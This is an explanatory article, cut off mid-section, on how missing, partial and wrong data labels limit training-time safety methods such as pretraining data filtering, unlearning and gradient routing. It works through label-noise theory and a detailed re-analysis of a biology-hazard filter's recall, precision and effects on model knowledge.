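# How Missing and Wrong Data Labels Limit Training-Time Safety Interventions

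## What are training-time safety interventions, and what do they need labels for?

A training-time safety intervention changes how an AI model learns, so that the finished model lacks some knowledge or behaviour that its developer considers dangerous. Typical targets are knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer may remove dangerous text from the training data, train the model to lose what it learned from such text, confine the knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can later delete, or tie parts of the model to named concepts. All of these methods need labels that show which items in the training data contain the dangerous material. A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far more than people could read, so software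 produces most of the labels, and many labels are missing or wrong.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in the function. To study data filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by the standards of the leading developers.

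The loss measures how badly the model predicts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the standard form for a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Researchers often use the loss as a stand-in for knowledge. For example, a model with a high loss on medical papers has probably learned little medicine.

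The gradient of the loss describes how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the loss and its gradient on a batch of text, then shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In ordinary training, any document can shift any parameter, so what the model learns about viruses ends up in the same parameters as what it learns about grammar.

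Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a broad corpus of mostly web pages. O'Brien and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens. The model picks up whatever helps it predict the text, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that capabilities arrive in this phase "essentially indiscriminately". Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, using the same kind of training step. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the parameters can use it to make the model comply with those requests.

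### Why developers act during training

The more familiar safeguards are added after pretraining. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) screen what users type and what the model writes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that these safeguards "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so an attacker who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals, can still reach that knowledge. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because an attacker can run the model without the screening and fine-tune the refusals away.

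Rathi and Radford conclude from many earlier studies that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. Keeping the underlying knowledge out from the start works better. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore missing knowledge. Models pretrained on filtered data resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biology text related to weapons, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

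That resistance is limited, because the same filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool fetched it. Developers therefore treat training-time methods as one layer among several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, which means using safeguards in training, in deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less harm.

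### The four families

Data filtering removes flagged data before the model trains on it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) scored each document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a cut-off, and pretrained new models on the rest. This method needs a yes-or-no label for every document in the corpus. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, so they need a yes-or-no label for every token. Filtering is already part of ordinary model development. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

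Unlearning further trains a model that has already learned dangerous material so that it loses that knowledge. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random vector while holding its activity on harmless text in place. It needs a labelled sample of each kind of text, but the rest of the corpus can stay unlabelled. However, fine-tuning quickly undoes the result. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a model of about a billion parameters, pretrained without most medical documents, needed to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. The filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, and adding RMU raised that only to 150,000. Mixing the unlearning steps into pretraining raised it to about 2.1 million.

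*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses labels to decide which parameters each training example may update. For example, text about virology mainly updates a block of parameters reserved for virology. After training, the developer sets that block to zero (ablation), which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. The labels are categories because the training procedure has to match each text to a block. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four such blocks, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Developers can keep or ablate each block separately, so one training run yields sixteen versions of the model.

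Concept supervision ties chosen parts of a network to ideas that people can name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used knee x-rays, each labeled with an arthritis grade and ten clinical ratings of features such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. Their model first predicted the ratings, then used only those ratings to predict the grade, so a radiologist could correct a wrong bone spur rating and see the grade change. The same design lets a developer reduce the influence of an unwanted concept in a language model.

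This family needs the most detailed labels of the four because each stretch of text needs its own list of concepts. Human annotators used to supply these lists, but some newer approaches use language models instead, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025). Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens.

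### Labelled and unlabelled data

Forget data is training data that carries knowledge or behaviour the developer doesn't want the model to have. Retain data is all the rest. Every document is one or the other, whether or not anyone has labelled it, but the developer never sees the true division. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the corpus into three parts: labelled forget data, labelled retain data and unlabelled data. The labelled parts hold the documents a classifier is confident about. The unlabelled part holds the others, which are a mix of forget and retain data.

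Much of the data can be unlabelled even when no label is wrong. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues used Spanish stories as forget data and English stories as retain data. In the version with perfect labels, they labelled every Spanish story but only a quarter of the English ones.

What happens to unlabelled data differs by method. A filter keeps unlabelled items, so the model trains on them as if they were harmless. Unlearning leaves them alone, although the model has already learned from them. In gradient routing, they typically update all the parameters, including the removable ones. Any forget data among the unlabelled items is missed forget data, and it can teach the model what the developer meant to keep out. A count of zero does not prove that none is left. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its training pool with 0% unsafe images is at 0% only according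 to the labeller used to build it.

### Five ways labels fall short

Some labels are wrong by chance. For example, a tired annotator might click the wrong button, a mistake that is equally likely on any document. Random error is the easiest kind to study because a researcher with correct labels can flip any chosen share of them and train again.

Systematic error follows a pattern. For example, a classifier trained on scientific papers may miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, news article or exam question. O'Brien and colleagues had expert labels for their biology classifier, but almost all of the labelled documents were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those other forms. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. The classifier that did best on this synthetic text made the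 filter worse when they added it to the pipeline for real documents. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

With partial labelling, some of the forget data has correct labels and the rest has none. Roland and colleagues did this deliberately by labelling only half of their training data. Partial labelling can also be part of the design in concept supervision. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) uses labels only to mark concepts as present, so a concept without a label may be either present or absent. Missing labels may fall at random or follow a pattern, so partial labelling can overlap with either random or systematic error.

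Labels can also be too coarse. An otherwise ordinary document may contain a single dangerous paragraph, and one label for the whole document will be wrong about either that paragraph or the rest. The classifier of O'Brien and colleagues scores a long document in pieces and flags all of it if any piece scores too high, so the harmless text is removed too. Keeping the document would leave the dangerous paragraph in the training data, and a few words can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even though it was trained on English documents with only an occasional French phrase.

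Finally, a label may mark a stand-in, or proxy, for the real target. Researchers often choose a proxy deliberately. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues measured success on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Proxies can be expensive too, and WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, according to its creators. In practical filtering, proxies are hard to avoid. A keyword list marks documents that use certain words, and Glarou and Jaggi point out that even a much better rule only estimates what a model will learn from the remaining text.

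### Precision, recall and threshold

A classifier gives each document a score and flags those that score above a threshold the developer picks. For a keyword list, the score can be a count of the listed terms in the document, with any document that contains two or more being flagged. Recall is the share of the forget data that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of the flagged data that is forget data.

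Suppose a corpus holds 400 million documents, 1% of them hazardous, and a filter with 98% recall flags 8.4% of the corpus. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has counted the hazardous documents. The other figures are rounded from those for O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 3,920,000 | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Harmless | 29,680,000 | 366,320,000 | 396,000,000 |
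| Total | 33,600,000 | 366,400,000 | 400,000,000 |

About 80,000 hazardous documents remain in the training data, roughly one in every 4,600 documents. Precision is only about 12%, because the developer discards nearly 30 million harmless documents to catch fewer than 4 million hazardous ones.

The filter's precision is low mostly because hazardous documents are rare. It wrongly flags only 7.5% of harmless documents, but there are 99 harmless documents for every hazardous one, so it flags far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 93%.

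A higher threshold would spare more harmless documents but let more hazardous ones through. O'Brien and colleagues also built a much more lenient filter, which passed the documents caught by the keyword list to a classifier and removed only those that scored above 0.5. It flagged 0.94% of the corpus, so 1% is a plausible guess for the true share of hazardous documents, though the flags also contain errors. The estimates depend heavily on this guess. With the same recall and number of flags, a true share of 0.1% would leave 8,000 hazardous documents in the data and give a precision of about 1%, while a true share of 5% would leave 400,000 and give a precision of 58%.

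The recall figure comes from test documents that already had labels, so it applies to the full corpus only to the extent that the corpus resembles those documents. It also doesn't show which 80,000 hazardous documents were missed. They could be spread across all kinds of hazardous documents, or they could include nearly every lecture transcript among them.

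## When do label errors average out, and when do they not?

The classifier that flags documents usually learns from labeled examples, and some of those labels are wrong. Because it learns a general rule from many examples, scattered mistakes among thousands of correct labels may hardly change that rule. The effect depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number.

### Random flips

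The true probability of a document is the chance that a document with its features is forget data. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a classifier works from limited features, and a dangerous and a harmless document may share them. Suppose annotators mark a forget document as retain with probability r1, and a retain document as forget with probability r0. A forget label can then arise in two ways. Either the document is forget data and kept its label, or it is retain data and its label flipped. Adding the two gives the observed probability, which is the chance that a document with these features carries a forget label:

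observed = (1 − r1) × true + r0 × (1 − true) = (1 − r1 − r0) × true + r0

A well-trained classifier will output the observed probability, since it learns only from the noisy labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this formula in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), assuming that r1 and r0 add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, every document has the same observed probability, so the labels carry no information.

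When both flip rates equal r, the formula becomes (1 − 2r) × true + r. A true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any r, and as long as r is below one half, every other document stays on the same side of that boundary. But documents move closer to the boundary, so the classifier needs more data to tell the two sides apart. With r = 0.4, for example, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.58 and 0.1 becomes 0.42, which shrinks the distance to the boundary from 0.4 to 0.08. On one small benchmark, Natarajan and colleagues reached 90.8% accuracy with correct labels and 88.5% after flipping 40% of them.

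Unequal error rates move the decision boundary. If annotators miss 60% of hazardous documents but never flag a harmless one (r1 = 0.6, r0 = 0), the observed probability is 0.4 times the true probability, so it never exceeds 0.4. A classifier that has learned these observed probabilities perfectly will flag nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5. The threshold has to move to the observed probability that corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, which is (1 − r1 + r0)/2, or 0.2 here.

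Another option is to correct the loss during training. Write F for the loss a document would add with a forget label and R for the loss it would add with a retain label. With the same flip rates, the corrected loss is 2.5F − 1.5R for a document labelled forget and R for a document labelled retain. A forget document keeps its label 40% of the time, so on average it adds 0.4 × (2.5F − 1.5R) + 0.6R, which equals F, the loss it would have added with a correct label. The corrected loss varies more from one example to the next, so training needs more examples. Developers rarely know the flip rates, but Natarajan and colleagues got good results by trying several values and keeping those that worked best on held-out noisy data.

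### When only some forget data has a label

The same mathematics applies to partial labelling. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, started with a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. The database included no examples of proteins without this role, and a larger general database contained an unknown number of further proteins that should have been listed. A developer with a collection of known hazardous documents and a huge unlabelled corpus is in a similar position.

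Their central assumption is that every forget document has the same chance c of carrying a label, whatever its content, and that no retain document carries one. This is the formula above with r1 = 1 − c and r0 = 0:

observed = c × true

Dividing the classifier's output by c therefore recovers the true probability. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c instead has the same effect. A developer who only wants to rank documents from most to least suspicious needs no correction, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

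The developer can also estimate c from the data. If a document is unmistakably forget data, its true probability is 1 and its observed probability is c. The average score on held-out labelled documents therefore estimates c, provided their content clearly identifies them as forget data. In a simulation where 20% of the positive examples had labels, Elkan and Noto estimated c as 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples.

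They then tested the method on 2,453 records from the protein list and 4,906 other records, 348 of which also belonged on the list. With complete labels, a classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.947. Without labels for those 348 records, dividing by c gave 0.931, and a refined version that counted each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative gave 0.942. This was a fairly easy test, since 88% of the positive records had labels.

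Partial labels also distort measurements of a classifier's performance. If c is 0.4 and a classifier flags exactly the forget documents, only 40% of the flagged documents will carry a label, so its precision will look like 40% when it is really 100%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such figures, but the correction requires the share of positives among the unlabelled data, which developers of safety filters usually don't know.

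### When the chance of a label depends on the content

In practice, labels are seldom spread at random. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, gives the example of medical records, where a diagnosis depends on whether the patient went to a doctor, which depends on income and how severe the symptoms are. Labels for hazardous text can be biased in a similar way. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' expert labels are skewed towards scientific papers.

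In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), the chance that a forget document with content x carries a label. The observed probability is then e(x) times the true probability. If the developer knows e(x), dividing by e(x) works as well as dividing by c did.

Problems arise when a developer divides by a single c anyway. Suppose there are 500 papers and 500 forum posts, all clearly hazardous to a reader, and annotators have labelled 80% of the papers but only 5% of the posts. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Elkan and Noto's method.

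| | Papers | Forum posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous documents with a label | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| Classifier's score for each | 0.80 | 0.05 | |
| Score divided by the estimated c (0.76) | 1 (capped) | 0.07 | |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The estimate of c is 0.76 because most of the labelled documents are papers. After the correction, an unmistakably hazardous forum post scores 0.07, and the classifier misses all 500 hazardous forum posts. A test on held-out labelled documents wouldn't reveal the problem. Papers make up 400 of the 425 labelled documents, so the test would show a recall of 94%, while the real figure is 50%.

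More data of the same kind doesn't help. Bekker and Davis call learning with an unknown propensity score "an ill-defined problem", because the labels alone fit two explanations for a document's low score equally well. The document may be unlikely to be forget data, or it may be of a kind that annotators rarely label.

Determining both the true probability and the propensity from the data requires a further assumption. Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity depends only on a few known attributes, such as the type of document, and that each type includes some examples whose class is certain. For instance, any web page with a "buy" button is commercial, however annotators found it. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume instead that the true probability and the propensity each follow a standard S-shaped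 curve, with different parameters, and prove that the data then determine both. A developer would have no obvious way to check that assumption on forum posts.

Handling papers and posts separately, each with its own c, would solve the problem in the table if the developer could estimate c for posts well, but that is hard when few posts have labels. *PUe* (2026), which proposes a method for biased labels of this kind, notes that errors become large when a wrong propensity estimate is close to zero. Suppose the developer estimates the number of hazardous posts by dividing the 25 labelled ones by their propensity, c. The correct value of 0.05 gives 500 posts, but an estimate of 0.02 gives 1,250. For papers, an error of the same size (0.77 instead of 0.80) changes the count only from 500 to 519. If no forum post has a label, the developer cannot estimate the number of hazardous posts this way.

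The most reliable fix is probably to have experts label a random sample of forum posts. This is expensive because hazardous posts are rare. If 1% of posts are hazardous, the experts would have to read about 10,000 posts to find 100 hazardous ones.

### Errors that vary from one example to the next

Wrong labels, like missing ones, tend to cluster on certain kinds of documents. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both flip rates depend on the content of each example. The formula for the observed probability still holds, with a separate r1 and r0 for every document. If the two rates are equal to each other for each document and below one half, the 50% boundary stays in place, even when some documents are far more likely to be mislabeled than others.

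That guarantee covers only the 50% boundary. A developer who wants high recall will choose a lower threshold, and Menon and colleagues prove that any other threshold requires knowing the flip rate of each document. Suppose the developer wants to flag everything with a true probability above 0.1. The matching threshold on the observed probability is 0.14 for documents with a 5% flip rate and 0.42 for documents with a 40% flip rate. No single threshold works for both groups. At 0.14, the filter would flag every document in the 40% group, because observed probabilities there start at 0.4. At 0.42, it would miss documents in the 5% group with true probabilities as high as 0.41.

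If label errors come from difficulty, so that annotators err most on borderline documents and least on clear ones, then under some further conditions the noisy scores still rank documents in the right order. A developer could then lower the filter's threshold until it catches enough hazardous documents in a small, carefully labelled sample. The forum posts don't fit this pattern, because they were clear to a reader and still had few labels.

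Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that label errors average out when each example's most likely noisy label is also its most likely true label. The extra error then shrinks as the training set grows, though heavy noise slows this down. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, their bound implies that training needs about 25 times as many examples to reach the same precision as with clean labels. More data doesn't help with examples where the two labels differ, because the classifier only becomes more confident in the wrong answer. With two classes, no method can guarantee an extra error below half the share of such examples.

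The share of examples whose most likely label is wrong can be small even when many individual labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in which human annotators had mislabelled 40%, and estimated that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4% of the images. A simple classifier built on features from a pretrained model reached 95.7% accuracy without any correction for noise. However, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that if nothing is known about where the errors fall, the unavoidable error in the worst case is proportional to the average noise rate. The paper concludes that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions.

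### How modern networks behave

Neural networks do worse than the theory predicts even under random noise, because they can memorise individual wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured this on three fairly old language models. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers flipped a chosen share of the training labels at random. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

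| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered each model's score by less than four points, but at 40% Qwen2 did little better than random guessing. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. When the labels were correct, typing errors in the reviews had little effect at any level. The paper also cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, was robust to artificial label noise but performed much worse under realistic label errors that depended on the text.

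In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) varied the structure of label errors while keeping their number about the same. They degraded small photographs, for example by lowering the contrast or adding grain, and had four classifiers label the results. They then trained new networks on the original photographs with those labels. For comparison, they used an existing dataset whose errors came from weak classifiers labeling undegraded photographs.

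The two kinds of error did similar harm when 10% to 20% of labels were wrong, but their effects differed at about 48%. At that level, ordinary training reached 63% accuracy on the comparison dataset and 59% to 61% on the datasets with labels from low-contrast and grainy photographs. Co-Teaching, a method designed to resist label noise, reached 66% on the comparison dataset but only 43% to 45% on the photograph-based datasets.

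Co-Teaching trains two networks, and each picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. It relies on wrong labels being harder to learn than right ones. In the degraded photographs, the errors were concentrated in what the researchers call attractor classes. Grain made many different things look like frogs, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" in that dataset showed one. Such consistent errors are easy to learn, so Co-Teaching can keep the wrong labels and discard correct ones. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also describes plausible wrong labels as harder to deal with than arbitrary ones.

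These experiments used photographs, but a text classifier could have the same problem. If a keyword list marks every hazardous post written in slang as harmless, "harmless" becomes an attractor class for slang. The classifier would learn that pattern easily, so a cleaning method that looks for labels with a high loss would probably miss these errors.

### Errors in the classifier's verdicts

Once trained, the classifier labels every document in the corpus. Mistakes in these labels don't average out, even when they are random.

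The corpus discussed earlier has 400 million documents, 4 million of them hazardous. A classifier could still learn the right 50% boundary from a large enough training set in which random errors had flipped 40% of the labels. But if random errors flipped 40% of the classifier's decisions about these documents, 1.6 million hazardous ones would stay in the corpus, and the developer would throw away about 158 million harmless ones.

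Wrong labels in a classifier's training set average out because they conflict with the correct labels on similar documents, which outweigh them. A language model trained on a filtered corpus has no such correction, because it sees only the text that passed the filter, not the labels. A hazardous document that the filter missed is ordinary, often accurate text on a dangerous subject, and no other document contradicts it. The hazardous documents that the filter caught can't offset it either, since they are no longer in the corpus.

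Random noise in the text itself is much less of a concern. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on web text mixed with varying amounts of random noise and found that the noise hardly changed their loss on clean text. Random noise has no consistent content for a model to learn, whereas missed documents on the same subject share content and so reinforce one another.

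More labelled examples make a classifier more accurate when the label errors are random. But if the classifier's recall is fixed, doubling the size of the corpus it is applied to doubles the number of documents it misses.

Errors in the classifier's training labels therefore affect a filtered language model only through the classifier's verdicts. If those errors were random and the training set was large, the verdicts may be nearly as good as if every label had been correct. If the errors were systematic, the verdicts reproduce them in full. In the example with papers and forum posts, the language model would train on all 500 hazardous posts, although the developer's own test had shown 94% recall.

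## How well does filtering documents with an imperfect classifier work?

How much a missed document matters depends on what a language model learns from it. Researchers can measure this directly by training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing what the models know. Two studies did this with very different labels. O'Brien and colleagues started from thousands of papers that experts had already sorted, while Chen and colleagues had to test their classifiers on text that a language model wrote for the purpose.

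### From expert-chosen papers to a filter

O'Brien and colleagues used two collections of biology papers assembled for WMDP, the benchmark of questions close to weapons work. The forget data were 24,453 papers that contain this kind of knowledge, and the retain data were 66,360 papers on general biology. The two sets were easy to separate with a keyword filter, because keywords had been used to keep the dangerous topics out of the general papers.

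The filter's first stage is a blocklist, a list of suspicious terms. The researchers gave 15,231 of the forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. Llama then judged whether each term on its own pointed to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Some are specific, such as "phlebovirus" and "filoviruses". Others, such as "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase" (an enzyme for copying DNA), often appear in harmless work.

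The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of its terms, and it flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the corpus. The strictest version of the filter removes every flagged document, while more lenient versions use a classifier to choose which of them to remove.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. Its training set held 198,184 documents from three kinds of source:

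| Source of the label | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's creators (mostly papers) | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers rewritten by a language model, with the original's label | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Fewer than a quarter of the hazardous examples are documents that an expert chose. Fewer than a tenth are web pages, although the pretraining corpus consists entirely of web pages.

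The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removes even some documents that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. They chose this value because it removed about 5% of the data for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. They based the threshold on how much data they were willing to lose, not on measured recall.

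Building both stages and running them on all the training data took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About two thirds of that went into making labels, for which Llama models rewrote papers and judged web pages. Filtering takes a larger share when measured in machine time. It occupied 80 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 15,600 for training a model. The 0.83% leaves out computation on ordinary processors, where the word search runs, which may explain part of the difference. Neither figure includes the experts' work on the original papers.

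### What the 98% recall measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on documents they had not used to build it. On papers and rewritten papers, it had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. When they added web pages to the test, recall rose to 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. They concluded that the filter probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents.

However, the web pages could not be used to measure how many hazardous pages the blocklist misses, because they all came from a sample of about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Llama then labelled each one as hazardous or harmless.

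The published figures fit this explanation exactly. The papers and rewrites include 9,782 hazardous documents, so a recall of 98.02% means the blocklist missed 194 of them. Adding 1,027 hazardous web pages, all flagged, raises the total to 10,809 and the recall to 98.21%, with the same 194 misses. The 6,637 harmless web pages, also all flagged, account for the whole drop in precision. The web pages raised the measured recall only because the blocklist had selected them.

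The remaining result is a recall of 98% on scientific papers and their rewrites. The rewrites make up three quarters of the hazardous documents in this part of the test, but the language model was instructed to keep all technical terminology in the lecture and article versions. A keyword filter will find such a lecture almost as easily as the original paper, whereas a real lecturer might use plainer words.

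Llama labeled about 11% of the flagged pages hazardous, which gives a rough estimate of the filter's precision on the web. This is far below the 44% precision on the mixed test, and it may still be too high because Llama was instructed to label borderline pages hazardous. If the sample was representative, the blocklist flagged about 3.9 million hazardous documents in the pretraining corpus, along with more than 30 million harmless ones.

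Recall on the web then depends on the share of hazardous documents among the 375 million that the blocklist did not flag. Nobody has measured this share, but the table shows how strongly it affects recall.

| Hazardous share of unflagged documents | Hazardous documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,700 | 80,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 200 | 1.9 million | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 million | 51% |

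The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, since few pages could explain dangerous virology in detail with fewer than two of the 6,178 technical terms. Still, a recall of 91% is plausible and would leave more than four times as many hazardous documents in the corpus as a recall of 98%.

A random sample of unflagged pages would help settle the question. If a sample of 14,000 contained no hazardous pages, a developer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 4,700 unflagged pages were hazardous. Llama had already classified five times that many flagged pages, so it could easily screen the sample first. Experts would then need to check the pages it marked as hazardous, because even a 1% false positive rate would produce 140 false alarms. They would also need to check some of the pages it didn't mark, in case it misses the same kinds of hazardous pages as the blocklist.

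O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They argue that recall must have been high enough because the filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed knowledge.

### What the filtered models knew

The questions came from WMDP-Bio, which has four answer options per question, so guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions from their multiple-choice test. They also ran a cloze test, in which the model sees only the question and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. This makes it harder to find the answer by comparing the options.

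Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing. Half of the annealing data was web text, and much of the rest was scientific papers and worked questions. Filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. The table gives accuracy in percent for every reported combination of filters. MMLU is a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and the general average combines it with three tests of common sense and reading.

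| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

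On the cloze test, every filter reduced the model's score to about chance. On the multiple-choice test, filtering removed only a third to a half of the model's advantage over guessing. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 18 points above chance, and those trained on filtered data scored 9 to 12 points above it.

The remaining advantage could come from knowledge in missed documents or from skill at guessing. A side experiment suggests that guessing plays some part. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite the forget papers with false technical content, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data of filtered models. They expected the false papers to lower the scores, but the scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biology vocabulary made the models better at spotting plausible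 options.

They also checked whether the filtered models were less familiar with exam questions, since the filter might have removed many such questions from the training data. Training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each. The gap between the two models stayed at roughly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain it.

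The differences between the filters are too small to rank them. The paper gives the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score as 43.0% in one table and 43.6% in another, and the averages of the two WMDP-Bio tests for the four filtered models lie within about one point of each other. But the comparison does show that a more precise filter can give nearly the same protection while removing fewer documents. Adding the classifier cut the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

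The much more lenient filter, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 2.02% of the annealing data. The researchers released a model trained on the data it kept but did not include that model in their table of filtering results, so the table doesn't show how well this filter worked.

Low precision did surprisingly little harm to general ability. MMLU fell by less than two points in the worst case, and the general average rose with three of the four filters, mainly because of one reading test. Yet even the filter with the classifier removed documents that have nothing to do with weapons. Random samples of what it took out of the annealing data included:

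- a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting code from copying
- a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring.

The classifier was trained only on English text, which may be why it misclassified translation exercises. A corpus of 410 million documents contains many stories about oil prices and basketball, so a model can still learn about these subjects if the filter removes some of them. Harmless virology documents are scarcer and more similar to the material the filter is meant to remove, and losing them would barely change a model's score on a broad exam.

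The low WMDP-Bio scores may make the filter's recall look higher than it is, because the test questions and the blocklist terms both come from papers in the forget collection. The filter is therefore likely to work best on the knowledge that the test covers. Dangerous knowledge that those papers don't discuss could pass through the filter without affecting the scores.

### Attempts to restore the knowledge

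A low score could also mean a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Fine-tuning is a good check, because hidden knowledge usually comes back after a little training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on WMDP's forget papers. The longest fine-tuning attack they found in ten earlier studies ran for 3,000 steps.

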